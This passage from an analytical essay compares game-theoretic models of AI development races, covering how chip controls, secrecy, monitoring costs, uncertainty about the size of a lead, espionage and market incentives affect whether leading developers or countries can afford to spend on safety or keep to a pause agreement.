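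In the model, chip controls lengthen the lead less than better secrecy does. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises the catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months and cuts the risk by 4.8 percentage points, while halving the spread of the leader's methods raises the catch-up time to 14.9 months and cuts the risk by 11.2 points. Gan does not estimate what either measure would cost, and a government may find it easier to count chips than to keep methods secret.

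A compute lead also makes an agreement easier to keep. While both countries pause, their stocks of chips grow, so a follower that cheats can catch up faster. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years, leaving the leader less time to respond. In Gan's example, both countries would stop finding the necessary monitoring worth its cost after about 19 months, far short of the five-year pause in Plan A. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not start without cheaper monitoring.

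### Why the models disagree about leads

The models reach different conclusions mostly because they differ on what a lead is worth to the company that holds it. In Armstrong's model, the leader only has to finish first, so it can use any advantage beyond that for precautions. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model earns more every day that it stays ahead, so each precaution costs it money. Frontier AI companies resemble the second case because they sell their AI models continuously, although some of their managers may believe there is a decisive finish line.

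Recent events also fit Fudenberg and Koh's model better. American companies began to slow down in 2026, when the danger had become harder to ignore but their lead had not grown. The slowdown is weak evidence for any one model, because public criticism had also grown.

### What the models leave out

The informed leader in Armstrong's model knows the exact gap. Suppose the gap is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5, so the right choice is 40 percent safety. A leader that thinks the gap is 0.15 chooses 30 percent and wastes part of its margin. A leader that thinks the gap is 0.25 chooses 50 percent, and a better-informed follower can then win with just under 30 percent. A mistake in either direction lowers the winner's safety by about ten points. Real errors in estimating the gap are larger, since the same DeepSeek model looked two or eight months behind depending on the tests. York calculated decades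 later that the United States might have postponed the hydrogen bomb without falling far behind, but Truman had no such calculation.

In Gan's model, the leader's methods spread only gradually, but espionage can remove a lead all at once. If the follower in Armstrong's model stole the leader's work after the leader chose 40 percent safety, the follower could win by choosing slightly less safety. A leader that feared theft would expect less benefit from caution and might hurry, although it could also spend on security.

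These models also treat each company or country as one decision-maker with fixed aims. But Truman had to satisfy Congress and the Joint Chiefs, AI executives have to satisfy shareholders and staff, and a change of government could end a pause early. Gan invented his national payoffs for illustration.

Finally, most of the models assume that compute spent on safety adds nothing to capability, though some safety work also improves capability. Fixing the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, would also make a better product. Jensen and colleagues allow for markets in which only safe systems sell, as with self-driving cars, and safety then costs a developer little or nothing. If much alignment research works like this, a leader can do it without falling behind. But such research would also bring more capable systems sooner, leaving less time for the safety work that customers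 do not pay for.
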